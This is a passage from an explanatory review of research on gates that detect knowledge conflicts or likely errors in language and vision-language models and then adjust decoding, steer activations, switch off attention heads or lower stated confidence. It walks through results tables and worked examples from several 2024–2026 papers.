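SABER was good at choosing between the retrieved document and the model's parametric knowledge. On one dataset, Llama-3.1-8B with SABER answered correctly in 97% of the cases where only the document led to the right answer and 88% of those where only parametric knowledge did. Ordinary retrieval scored 100% and 2%, because it nearly always followed the document.

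The next table shows results when the systems could abstain. The baseline is the best-scoring prompting method, in which the model was told to weigh the document against its own knowledge and allowed to say "I don't know".

| Model | SABER: coverage | SABER: errors among answers | Prompting: coverage | Prompting: errors among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.0% | 16.2% | 59.8% | 28.8% |
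| Qwen-2.5-7B | 58.5% | 12.9% | 81.6% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.6% | 17.2% | 70.7% | 41.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 60.0% | 17.0% | 73.0% | 44.8% |

SABER withheld more answers on three of the models, which accounts for some of its lower error rate. When Zhu and colleagues adjusted the threshold to match the prompting method's coverage, SABER still made 19% to 53% fewer errors.

These are estimates of correctness, and SABER never measures conflict itself. If both answers look reliable but disagree, at least one of them is usually wrong, but SABER gives the one with the higher estimate. A check for disagreement could flag such cases. SABER also takes a lot of computation, since it must generate and evaluate six lines of reasoning before choosing an answer.

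### Separating ambiguity from error

Uncertainty is a poor warning of error when a question has several good answers. Samples may then disagree even though all of them are right. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, tried to correct for this with two error predictors, called experts, one for ambiguous questions and one for unambiguous ones. A third predictor estimates a, the chance that the question is ambiguous, and the system blends the experts' outputs:

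score = (1 − a) · E_unambiguous(x) + a · E_ambiguous(x)

Here x is a set of uncertainty measures, such as token probability and semantic entropy. If a is 0.8, the expert for ambiguous questions supplies 80% of the score. The researchers also tried a weighted sum, R = −s + λa, where s is a score trained to be higher for correct answers and λ sets the weight of ambiguity. The system withholds the answers with the highest R first.

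They measured success with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 if the system withholds answers at random and 1 if it withholds every wrong answer before any correct one. The table shows results for Qwen3-14B when the error predictors used all the uncertainty measures.

| Questions | No ambiguity estimate | Gated experts | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, many of them ambiguous | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.562 |
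| TriviaQA, mostly clear | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.813 |

The improvements were much larger for some single measures. With semantic entropy alone, gated experts raised the ratio from 0.421 to 0.513 on AmbigQA and from 0.641 to 0.759 on TriviaQA.

Ambiguity may not explain all of this. The system detected ambiguity only moderately well, with AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.73 across models and datasets. When the researchers replaced its estimates on TriviaQA with the dataset's ambiguity labels, the ratio was 0.788 with gated experts and 0.778 with the weighted sum, about the same as with no ambiguity information. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that graded estimates are more useful than yes-or-no labels, but the estimates may instead carry other information about errors. The researchers also chose some settings using the same questions they used for the AmbigQA and TriviaQA results, which may have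 inflated the scores.

The same design could use a conflict score instead of the ambiguity score *a*. One expert would learn what predicts errors when sources or answers compete, and the other would handle all other cases. Ambiguity can't substitute for internal conflict, because a question can be clear even when a document contradicts what the model learned.

### Which combinations have used a conflict signal?

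None of these studies tested any of the four rules with an explicit measure of internal conflict. They tested the last three only with other signals:

- **Both high:** not tested.
- **Weighted sum:** tested with ambiguity in place of conflict.
- **Trained classifier:** tested with hidden states or a probe for wrong answers in place of a conflict score.
- **Confident-only probe:** tested as a detector of errors, which is all the rule requires.

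The closest test of conflict and confidence together comes from Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*. Their method runs a model with and without a document and compares the two sets of probabilities for the next token. The conflict score s measures how far the two sets differ, from 0 to 1. Confidence then determines which side to favour. The method sets τ = 1 + s if the top probability is higher with the document and τ = 1 − s otherwise, and gives each token y a probability proportional to:

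p_without(y)^(1 − τ) · p_with(y)^τ

Suppose a false document says that the capital of France is Lyon. Without the document, the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90 and "Lyon" 0.05. With it, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.70. The conflict score is about 0.42, and the model is more confident without the document, so τ is 0.58. "Paris" then scores 0.38 and "Lyon" 0.23, so the model answers correctly.

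When the document was false and the model had known the answer, this raised the share of exactly correct answers from 1–5% to 16–33% in tests on four models. Conflict alone did not reliably indicate which side was right. For example, checking whether the two top tokens differed identified the right side barely better than chance.

But the models still got at least two-thirds of these questions wrong. Trusting the more confident side fails whenever a false document makes the model more certain, which Zhou, Medina and Chawla found can happen. The method also lowered Qwen2.5-7B's share of exact answers from 60% to 48% on a standard set of questions with correct documents. Because it measures conflict from output probabilities, it would miss competition that is visible only in hidden states.

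Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification*, compute a conflict score from inside the model by treating the numbers in its last hidden state as evidence for or against each possible output. The score is high when strong evidence points both ways, and a separate ignorance score is high when there is little evidence. Hallucinations about images tended to have high conflict, while failures on unfamiliar kinds of image had high ignorance. Both scores need only one run of the model, so they would be practical in a gate. The researchers used them to detect failures and compared them with confidence measures, but did not test a rule that requires both high confidence and high conflict.

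Such a rule will work only if conflict predicts error among the confident answers. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) describe a case where it might not. They planted a wrong result in an early step of multi-step arithmetic problems and let five model variants continue. Probes detected the corrupted step with AUROCs above 0.98 but were close to chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong. Stated confidence didn't predict errors either. It took only two values, and answers were wrong about equally often at both. By contrast, Qi and colleagues found that higher conflict scores went with many more errors when tools were renamed. Developers would therefore have to check each kind of conflict separately before building it into a gate.

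## Can a gate correct the answer while it is being written?

A model that reasons in writing builds each sentence on the ones before it, so an early mistake can spread. One model in the study by Tang and colleagues made such a mistake with the blue apples. It first listed blue among the colours in the picture, but then described the apples as red, and every later step relied on the apples being red. To account for the blue, it assigned the colour to a bell pepper that it called yellow and orange in the same sentence. Its final answer, "No", followed from what it had already written.

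A gate that intervened at the word "red" might have corrected the whole answer. It would need a signal that appears in time and an action that improves the next token.

### Three ways to step in

Tang and colleagues tested three interventions on models answering questions with built-in conflicts. None of them changes the model's weights.

Visual contrastive decoding runs the model twice, once with the real image and once with a blank one, and exaggerates the difference between the two sets of logits:

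corrected logit = with image + 0.8 × (with image − with blank image)

Suppose the model is about to name the colour of the apples. With the picture, "red" has a logit of 6 and "blue" has 5. With a blank image, "red" still has 6, because it comes from learned knowledge, but "blue" drops to 2. The correction leaves "red" at 6 and raises "blue" to 7.4, so the model writes "blue". The method applies the same correction at every token, without a gate. It also doesn't help when the prompt contradicts learned knowledge, because the picture is irrelevant to that conflict.

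Steering moves the hidden state away from conflict. Tang and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state of tokens in conflict from the average for tokens without conflict, then scaled the result to a length of 1. They added this vector at the layer the probe reads. They describe two ways to apply it: at every token, or only when the probe's combined probability for the three kinds of conflict exceeds a threshold. Only the second is a gate. They report a single set of steering results, so their work doesn't show whether the threshold helps.

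Probe-guided choice uses the conflict probe to pick each token:

1. Take the five most probable next tokens.
2. Append each one in turn, run the model one step further and record the hidden state.
3. Use the probe to convert each hidden state into P, the probability that no conflict is active.
4. Write the token with the highest score, (1 − α)·log p + α·P, where p is the token's ordinary probability and α sets the probe's influence.

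With α = 0.6, the value that Tang and colleagues used, the probe can overrule a clear favourite:

| Token | p | P | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.4 × (−0.357) + 0.6 × 0.2 = −0.023 |
| "blue" | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.4 × (−1.386) + 0.6 × 0.9 = −0.015 |

"Blue" narrowly wins. The rule has no threshold, but it changes nothing when the probe scores all five candidates the same, so it behaves like a soft gate. It requires an extra run of the model for each candidate.

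The formula also limits what the method can do about confident errors. Two values of P can differ by at most 1, which is worth 0.6 points, the same advantage a token gets from being 4.5 times as probable as its rival. Any token with a probability above about 82% therefore wins regardless of the probe's reading. If the model is 95% sure of "red" when it reaches that word, the rule can't stop it, though it might still change an earlier, less certain token that leads there. Tang and colleagues also print a second version of the rule, which multiplies p by e^(αP). With the same α, this version would keep "red" in the example and could never overturn a token above about 65%.

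### What happened to the conflict rate

Tang and colleagues measured the conflict rate, the share of tokens for which the probe's most likely label is some kind of conflict. The table shows the results for two of the three models.

| Model and conflict | No intervention | Contrastive decoding | Steering | Probe-guided choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision, image against learned knowledge | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
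| R1-Onevision, image against text | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| R1-Onevision, learned knowledge against text | 0.15 | – | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.2V, image against learned knowledge | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.2V, image against text | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.2V, learned knowledge against text | 0.11 | – | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Contrastive decoding made Llama worse, raising its image-text conflict rate from 0.03 to 0.15, but on the same questions it halved the rate for the third model, Ocean-R1-7B, from 0.10 to 0.05. Steering helped both smaller models when image and text disagreed, but it raised the conflict rate for R1-Onevision when the prompt contradicted learned knowledge.

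Probe-guided choice did best. Its largest drop, from 0.10 to 0.02, matches Tang and colleagues' headline 80% reduction. But the method barely affected Llama. Elsewhere in the paper, they report a 67% reduction for Llama, which none of its rows in this table supports.

A lower conflict rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors, especially when image and text disagree. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt describes a burning electric bus, but the photograph shows a horse-drawn tram. The model pointed out each mismatch and relied on the photograph, yet the probe marked 19 of its tokens as conflict between image and text. A rule that avoids such tokens could make a model less likely to mention a false description, even to refute it. The largest drop in conflict rate in the table is for this image-text conflict.

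Tang and colleagues therefore also used a language model as a judge. It split each response into factual claims and checked them against whichever source the benchmark treats as reliable. With probe-guided choice, more claims were supported and obvious errors fell by about 30%. Contrastive decoding did even better where the image contradicted learned knowledge, halving the share of contradicted claims. Yet on those questions the probe recorded more conflict in two of the three models, so its conflict rate seems to be a poor guide to errors in the text.

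Contrastive decoding can also raise a benchmark score without making the model use the image more. *CONCOR* (2026) notes that it may improve accuracy just by making the model answer "yes" more often. A model biased this way would get the blue apples right even if it had never detected their colour. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) goes further and attributes the gains on standard tests to changed decoding behaviour, not to fewer hallucinations.

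### Why one direction was easier

Tang and colleagues tried pushing the models forward, toward the source the benchmark treats as reliable, and in reverse, toward the competing source. The benchmark treats the image as reliable if the conflict involves one, and learned knowledge otherwise. Forward pushes generally improved the text, while most reverse pushes made it worse or had little effect.

They suggest that the models already regard one source as more reliable, and that an intervention can strengthen this preference but hardly reverse it. They also mention that training may bias models towards whatever the user supplies. Such a bias should produce the opposite result when a prompt contradicts learned knowledge, because the reverse push then favours the user's text.

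The experiment's design allows simpler explanations. The probe's training labels largely tie conflict to false claims, so a high P mostly means that the text looks true, and choosing tokens by P is bound to push the answer towards the truth. Tang and colleagues accept that the probe mainly suppresses conflict and does little to enforce a chosen source.

The prompts pushed in the same direction. Those that contradicted learned knowledge included an instruction to answer from the model's own knowledge if the suggested reasons were wrong. The tram question included an instruction to prioritise the image if it conflicted with the text. A reverse push had to work against these instructions. Finding the same asymmetry in three models doesn't rule out this explanation, since all three faced the same kinds of prompts and two are fine-tuned versions of the same model.

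Forward is the useful direction anyway for a gate meant to correct errors, but it is hard to know which direction is forward in real use. The benchmark labels the correct source in advance, whereas a user's photograph may be doctored, and a document that contradicts the model may be more recent than its training data.

### What fell by 55%?

Tang and colleagues state in their introduction that their methods can suppress high-confidence errors by up to 55%, which sounds like the correction rate a gate designer would want to know. They don't identify the result behind this figure, so any explanation of it has to be inferred from their tables.

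The closest match is a measure called confidence-adjusted conflict. When image and text disagreed, probe-guided choice reduced it from 0.09 to 0.04 on Ocean-R1, a 56% drop based on the rounded values. However, the table lists the change as 0.04, so the unrounded drop was probably a little smaller, and even this match is loose.

Confidence-adjusted conflict is the average of q·u over all tokens. For each token, q is the total probability that the probe assigns to the three kinds of conflict, or 1 − P. The probe's certainty, u, is 1 − H/log 4, where H is the entropy of its four probabilities.

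| Probabilities: no conflict, then three kinds of conflict | q | u | q·u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.90, 0, 0 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.01, 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.01 |

A token scores highly only if the probe is sure that a conflict is active. The score doesn't depend on how confident the model is in its answer or whether the answer is right. For example, "red" could get the same score whether the model is 99% or 40% sure of it. If the 55% comes from this score, "high-confidence" refers to the probe's confidence, and "errors" are tokens that the probe associates with conflict.

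The probe used to score the results also chose the tokens. The rule favours candidates with a high P, and the measure falls as P rises, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. Even a probe fitted to random labels would show a drop if it were used for both. Tang and colleagues also used the probe's scores to tune the strength of their interventions, keeping the setting with the highest average P.

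Another candidate is the judge's obvious error rate, the share of claims that the judge finds, with a confidence of at least 0.8, to contradict the reliable source. "High-confidence" would then describe the judge. Tang and colleagues report that probe-guided choice lowered this rate by about 30%, not 55%. This is better evidence that the text improved, because the judge reads the model's writing rather than its activations. If 10 of every 100 claims were obvious errors before, about 7 would be afterwards. But one answer can contain several claims, and a model can get a detail right and still reach the wrong conclusion, so neither measure shows how many confident wrong answers became correct.

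### Switching off the heads that drive the error

*Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MACI, a gate that acts on attention heads instead of tokens. It is designed for questions that assume something false about an image. For example, if a photograph shows a dog on a sofa and the user asks about the cat on the sofa, MACI is meant to keep the model from answering as if there were a cat.

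The researchers first looked for the heads responsible, using a technique called path patching. They ran the model on the misleading question and on a neutral question about the same image. Then they reran the misleading question with the output of one head replaced by its output from the neutral run, and measured the change in

L = log p("cat") − log p("dog")

If L drops from 0.8 to 0.5, the head was pushing the model towards the cat and is called a driving head. If L rises, the head was pushing the model away from the cat and is called a resisting head. The effects are averages over 256 examples for each of five open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

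The driving heads had about 1.5 times as much total influence as the resisting heads, and their influence was less concentrated. The top five driving heads accounted for 14% of all driving influence, while the top five resisting heads accounted for 27% of all resisting influence. To check that these roles held when the models wrote normally, the researchers set the outputs of selected heads to zero. The models went along with fewer false assumptions without the driving heads and more without the resisting heads. Removing the same number of random heads made little difference.

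MACI turns this into a gate. A probe reads the average output of 40 resisting heads at the last token of the prompt and estimates the probability that the question conflicts with the image. If that probability exceeds a threshold, the gate zeroes the outputs of the driving heads (30 to 64 of them, depending on the model). The driving heads would have worked almost as well for detection, but MACI uses the resisting heads so that the gate doesn't alter the heads that supply its signal.

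The probe separated misleading questions from neutral ones with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.95. On a type of misleading question not seen in training, about an object's attributes, it reached 0.77 to 0.89. The probe detects an objective conflict before the answer begins, but it doesn't predict whether the model will be misled. Qwen2.5-VL-7B accepted the false assumption in only 29% of cases, so even with perfect detection, about 71% of the misleading questions that triggered the gate would not have misled the model.

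The table compares using the gate with switching off the driving heads for every question. The last two columns show accuracy on neutral questions, where the gate should do nothing.

| Model | Misled: no intervention | Misled: heads always off | Misled: gated | Neutral accuracy: no intervention | Neutral accuracy: gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.8% | 22.5% | 24.1% | 78.2% | 77.7% |
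| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.5% | 25.9% | 26.4% | 74.7% | 74.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 44.4% | 22.4% | 26.2% | 71.9% | 70.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.0% | 42.9% | 46.8% | 73.5% | 68.8% |
| LLaVA-7B | 86.4% | 66.1% | 67.6% | 63.4% | 56.9% |

The gate kept between 75% and 93% of the improvement from switching the heads off every time. Its benefit over the ungated version is unclear because the tables give no neutral accuracy for that version. With the gate, neutral accuracy fell by less than two points in three models, but by 4.7 points in InternVL3 and 6.5 in LLaVA. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the probe may have misfired in these two models, or that their driving heads may also be useful when there is no conflict.

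These losses depend on which judge marks the answers. A second judge found a loss of only 1.5 points for LLaVA but 2.2 for Qwen3-VL, where the first judge had found almost none. Both judges found that MACI reduced the number of misled answers in every model.

An answer that rejects the false assumption can still be wrong, so these figures are not correction rates either. The average answer quality rating fell for four of the five models and stayed the same for Qwen3-VL. The researchers did not measure the models' confidence, so it is unknown how many of the prevented errors were confident ones.

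Visual contrastive decoding, tested for comparison, reduced the share of misled answers from 28.8% to 25.1% in Qwen2.5-VL but also lowered neutral accuracy by nine points. It made Qwen3-VL easier to mislead.

### Does a gate beat constant intervention?

Research on text-only models offers a cleaner comparison, and the basic tradeoff was already clear in 2024. Context-aware decoding, an earlier method for making a model follow a supplied document, gives each token a score of

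p_with × (p_with / p_without)^α

where the two probabilities come from running the model with and without the document, and α is normally fixed at 1. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *AdaCAD*, replaced the fixed α with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities. This number runs from 0, if the two sets are identical, to 1, so the correction is strong only when the document changes the model's prediction a lot.

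A fixed α can make the model choose the wrong token even when the document and the model agree. Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.50 with the document and 0.70 without it, while an irrelevant token has 0.02 with it and 0.001 without it. At α = 1, the right token scores 0.36 and the irrelevant one 0.40, because the document made the irrelevant token 20 times as likely. At α = 0.28, the right token scores 0.46 and the irrelevant one 0.05.

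Wang and colleagues compared the methods using Llama-3-70B on two sets of questions. One had passages with swapped names, which contradicted what the model had learned. For the other, they edited the passages to agree with the model's own answers.

| Method | Passage contradicts the model | Passage agrees with the model |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 51.6% | 88.2% |
| Constant correction | 79.6% | 64.0% |
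| Adaptive correction | 62.8% | 86.4% |

Adaptive correction avoided nearly all of the damage but lost more than half of the benefit. If these accuracies held for any mixture of the two sets, leaving the model alone would be best when fewer than about 14% of questions involved a conflict, constant correction would be best above about 57%, and adaptive correction would be best in between. Ordinary use may well fall below 14%, though Wang and colleagues also found that adaptive correction beat no intervention on average across six standard datasets.

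On the conflicting set, an answer counts as accurate if it follows the passage, even though the swapped name usually makes the passage false. Adaptive correction can only push the answer towards the document, so it would reinforce the error if the document were wrong. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, by Jiang and colleagues, describes a method that can push either way and includes these older methods as special cases.

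Later methods choose more explicitly when to apply a correction. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) reports that constant correction lowered accuracy by an average of 8.1% when conflict was rare. Its system predicts whether a question involves a conflict, uses that prediction to choose between two decoding paths, and outperforms AdaCAD. The method in *Accept or Repair* (2026) checks whether the passage supports the first answer and applies the correction only if it doesn't.

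Gates can also control steering. In *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025) present MERA, whose signal is likely error and not conflict. A probe computes w·h, an estimate of the model's error, from the hidden state h. If the estimate is at or below a threshold, nothing happens. Otherwise MERA adds the smallest vector that brings it down to the threshold:

v = ((threshold − w·h) / |w|²) · w

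If the predicted error is 0.8, the threshold is 0.5 and |w|² is 4, MERA adds −0.075w, which lowers the predicted error by 0.075 × 4 = 0.3, bringing it to the threshold. A larger predicted error gets a larger correction.

MERA chooses its threshold by testing ten values on a separate set of labelled questions. If none improves accuracy by a large enough margin, MERA never steers on that task. The margin is √(log(2K/δ)/(2N)), where K is the number of thresholds, N the number of questions and δ the accepted risk of a false result. With ten thresholds, 500 questions and a risk of 1%, accuracy on those questions must rise by almost nine percentage points for MERA to steer.

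Hedström and colleagues tested MERA on six versions of small models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. On yes/no questions, steering Llama with one constant vector made it lose 5% of its correct answers. With MERA controlling when and how strongly to apply the same vector, steering removed 52% of the errors. On a sentiment task, constant steering made Qwen lose 85% of its correct answers, and MERA prevented this by not steering.

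MERA's caution also left some errors uncorrected. On a spam test, a constant vector removed 88% of Llama's errors, while MERA removed none because it again did not steer. But the same constant vector made every answer wrong when the researchers read the model's answer from a different token, so the 88% figure is unreliable. On professional-level exam questions, MERA in its main form improved only one of the six models and left the others unchanged. These comparisons also can't show how much the gate itself helps, because MERA controls both whether to steer and how strongly.

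Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared gated and constant steering towards "I don't know" in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They adjusted the constant steering until it spoiled as many correct answers as the gated steering did. Gated steering then turned more uncertain errors into abstentions in all three models: 29% against 25% in Llama, 25% against 12% in Qwen, and 17% against 15% in Gemma. Their gate responded to signs that the model could not reach a correct answer, not to conflict. A gate based on the entropy of the first answer token was sometimes better and sometimes worse, so using the hidden state had no clear advantage over using the output.

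### Acting too late

A gate that acts only after an error appears may leave that error in the text. Cheng and colleagues argue in *Steering When Necessary* that intervening after detecting a deviation is often too late. Their system goes back, replaces the tokens where the model deviated and steers it from there. In the blue apples example, this would mean deleting "red" and everything after it instead of hoping that the model would later contradict itself. *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* also aims to stop errors from growing. It monitors selected attention heads and corrects their output as soon as it drifts too far from the pattern seen in correct reasoning, and it outperforms constant steering.

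Tang and colleagues' probe-guided choice avoids some of this delay by checking each candidate before the model commits to it, but the check covers only one token ahead. In the heart attack example, the model correctly explained how the condition differs from cardiac arrest and rejected several of the false statements in the prompt. It then accepted the false claim that both conditions involve too little blood reaching the heart. The probe's conflict signal rose only when the model began to assess those statements, so a gate would have had little time to act.

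### A readable signal may not be a usable one

Even a timely and accurate signal may not provide the information a gate needs to fix the answer. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) describes a probe that predicted correctness moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.716, or 0.610 on a separate test set, but steering with a fixed vector did not correct the errors. The same steering procedure did change how the model refused requests, so a faulty implementation is unlikely to explain the failure.

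One possible reason is that the direction that best reveals a property is different from the one that best changes it. Sadeghi and Becker tested directions ranging from a good probe to the difference between two averages, keeping the side effects on unrelated text equal. For truthfulness, the best probe changed the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference between averages did. This favours the kind of vector Tang and colleagues used for steering over one made from probe weights, like MERA's. It doesn't explain every failure, since Tang and colleagues still got poor results with some models.

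The strength of the added vector may be part of the problem. Tang and colleagues added a vector of length 1 in every model, but hidden states can be far longer in one model than in another, so the same vector may affect some models much more than others. Sadeghi and Becker set the vector's length as a fraction of the hidden state's length.

Confident errors were the hardest to move. Sadeghi and Becker called an error confident if none of six answers was correct and at least four of five samples repeated the same wrong answer, and uncertain if at most two did. Constant steering towards "I don't know" produced these increases in abstention:

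| Model | Uncertain errors | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44 points | 5 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30 points | 4 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18 points | 2 points |

Pushing in a random direction also affected uncertain errors more than confident ones, which suggests that uncertain answers change under almost any disturbance. Steering rarely produced a correct answer, even when the model had given one in another sample. It corrected 11% of such errors in Llama and 3% in each of the other two models, while a random push corrected 6% to 9%. The groups were small, with 33 to 71 questions each, and the steering vector pointed towards abstention rather than the right answer. A vector built to bring out the right answer might do better, but for these confident errors, none of the six answers showed any sign that the model could produce it.

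## Can a gate lower stated confidence, disclose the conflict or withhold the answer?

A gate can keep an answer from misleading someone by changing what the user receives, even if it leaves the model's reasoning alone. Suppose a model has concluded that the fruit bowl in a photograph contains no blue apples. Without access to the right answer, a gate could cut the model's stated confidence from 95% to 40%, add a note that the photograph seems to conflict with what the model learned about apples, or withhold the answer.

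A gate needs a signal of likely error to lower stated confidence, because lower confidence is appropriate only if the answer is probably wrong. To disclose a conflict, it needs only a signal that the sources disagree, because the disclosure is then accurate even if the answer is right. It can use either signal to withhold the answer.

### Turning an unwarranted "yes" into "no"

Probe-Conditioned Head Intervention (PCHI), a gate that Li and colleagues built for mathematics problems, lowers the model's stated confidence. It acts during the six fixed tokens between the model's answer and the "yes" or "no" in the confidence field. Software can insert these tokens itself, so PCHI can alter the model's computation over them without changing the solution. Li and colleagues did not intervene earlier because changing the hidden states during the solution could make the model reason badly.

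PCHI uses a probe to estimate the probability p that a confident answer is wrong. If p is at least 0.5, PCHI multiplies the output of each attention head in the next four layers by 1 + (g − 1)p, where g is a learned number. This can weaken or strengthen a head, depending on g. For example, if g = 1.5 and p = 0.6, the output grows by 30%.

The researchers kept the model and the probe fixed and trained only the values of g, 128 of them for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 32 for Gemma3-4B. Let Δ be the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" before the intervention, and Δ′ the same gap afterwards. Training minimises the sum of three penalties:

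1. For confident errors, the average of max(0, Δ′ − m). This stays positive until the gap falls to a target, m.
2. For confident correct answers, the average of max(0, 0.7Δ − Δ′). This is positive only if an answer loses more than 30% of its original gap.
3. For every head, 0.05 × |g − 1|. This discourages changes to heads that don't help.

The second penalty discourages PCHI from shrinking the gap too much on correct answers. If a correct answer starts with a gap of 4, PCHI can shrink the gap to 2.8 without penalty, but shrinking it to 1 incurs a penalty of 1.8. The first two penalties are each averaged over their own group, so the larger group can't outweigh the smaller one.

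Li and colleagues tested PCHI at the last of the six tokens, where the model computes its "yes" or "no", and at the five earlier tokens together. The AUROC in the table measures how well the model's confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones.

| Model and method | Correction rate | Damage rate | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no intervention | – | – | 21.9 points | 0.665 |
| Qwen, steering | 0.1% | 0.0% | 21.9 points | 0.667 |
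| Qwen, PCHI at the last token | 82.2% | 10.8% | 11.7 points | 0.903 |
| Qwen, PCHI at five earlier tokens | 63.3% | 5.1% | 9.2 points | 0.911 |
| Gemma, no intervention | – | – | 26.3 points | 0.768 |
| Gemma, steering | 0.5% | 0.0% | 26.2 points | 0.768 |
| Gemma, PCHI at the last token | 52.5% | 11.6% | 16.9 points | 0.817 |
| Gemma, PCHI at five earlier tokens | 9.5% | 0.7% | 23.6 points | 0.821 |

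On Qwen, the joint version changed fewer confident errors to "no" but did less than half as much damage. The rise in AUROC is better evidence of selectivity than the fall in ECE, because a uniform cut in confidence could also lower ECE.

Gemma gained less, and its joint version did very little. An earlier token can affect the "yes" or "no" only if later tokens copy information from it, so its influence may weaken along the way. The researchers therefore limited what the six tokens could read in the layers after the probe. When these tokens could read only the model's answer, not the problem or the reasoning, the joint version corrected 40.4% of Gemma's confident errors and damaged 6.1% of its confident correct answers. This was the best of four limits compared on the same problems used for the final results, so the figures may slightly overstate the benefit. Gemma's probe also separated right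 from wrong answers less well than Qwen's at almost every token and layer.

The steering baseline added a vector pointing from confident errors towards doubtful ones. Its failure is only weak evidence against steering in general. Qwen expressed almost no doubt on the validation problems. If the training problems were similar, at most about 125 of the 5,000 training answers were doubtful, and some of those were correct. The researchers also tried strengths only up to 8, which may be small compared with the length of the hidden state.

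A more informative comparison would be a rule that prints "no" whenever p is at least 0.5. The user would see the same kind of change, without any alteration to the attention heads. PCHI can change a "yes" only when p meets that threshold, so this rule would correct at least as many confident errors at the last token, though it would also turn at least as many correct answers into wrong ones. Li and colleagues don't report this comparison, so it is unclear how much the attention-head step adds to the probe.

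The tests covered only mathematics problems with a fixed format and a confidence field with two options, and the layers had to be chosen separately for each model. In conversation, no fixed tokens separate an answer from a statement of confidence, and people express many degrees of doubt.

PCHI's probe also responds to likely error, not internal conflict. The problems included no second source that could contradict the model, and the probe doesn't distinguish errors that involved two competing results from simple mistakes.

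### Matching confidence to an internal estimate

PCHI can only lower confidence. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, steer it up or down, towards the model's own chance of being right. They tested three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using this method:

1. Have the model attempt each training question 50 times, and fit a probe that predicts the share of correct attempts from the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model starts to answer.
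2. On separate questions, steer the model at strengths from −2 to +2 and record the average confidence it states at each strength.
3. For a new question, use the probe's prediction as the target. If the probe predicts 40%, find the strength that gives 40% confidence on average.
4. Apply that strength while the model rates its confidence without solving the problem. It solves the problem in a separate, unsteered run.

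On a set of competition mathematics problems, the expected calibration error of stated confidence fell from 14.9 to 3.7 points for Llama-3.1-8B, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral-7B and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen2.5-7B. The paper describes this as a four- to sevenfold improvement, but the reduction is about threefold for Qwen and more than tenfold for Mistral.

The separate run in step 4 is important because when the model rated its confidence and solved the problem in the same reply, stronger steering of its confidence made its answers less accurate. Miao and Ungar measured the cosine similarity between the direction in the hidden states associated with high stated confidence and the one associated with high accuracy. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. It reached 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as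 −0.63 when the model did both tasks at once. Li and colleagues avoid the same risk by intervening only after the answer.

Miao and Ungar also found that the probes for accuracy and stated confidence used almost perpendicular directions, with a similarity below 0.04. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular, so this suggests that the two signals are largely separate. Miao and Ungar conclude that these models contain information about their likely accuracy but don't use it when stating their confidence.

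Their method adjusts confidence on every question, so it is not a gate, and they report no correction or damage rates. It estimates the model's accuracy on the question, not whether a particular answer is right. If the model gets a question right in 70% of attempts, the target confidence is 70% whether its answer is right or wrong. The method should work better on questions the model always gets wrong, where the target should be close to zero. But Yax and colleagues found that predictions made before answering tend to track consistency instead of accuracy when test questions differ from the training data. A consistent error on an unfamiliar topic could therefore still get a high target.

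As with PCHI, a developer could skip the steering and display the probe's estimate. That would also avoid collecting the 50 steered ratings per question that Miao and Ungar averaged to get each confidence score.

### Suppressing the parts that inflate confidence

Another approach is to find and weaken the components that raise stated confidence. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) did this in two 3-billion-parameter models in *Wired for Overconfidence*. The models answered factual questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers replaced each wrong answer in the conversation with the true one, selected the cases where this sharply lowered the model's confidence, and traced which components accounted for the difference.

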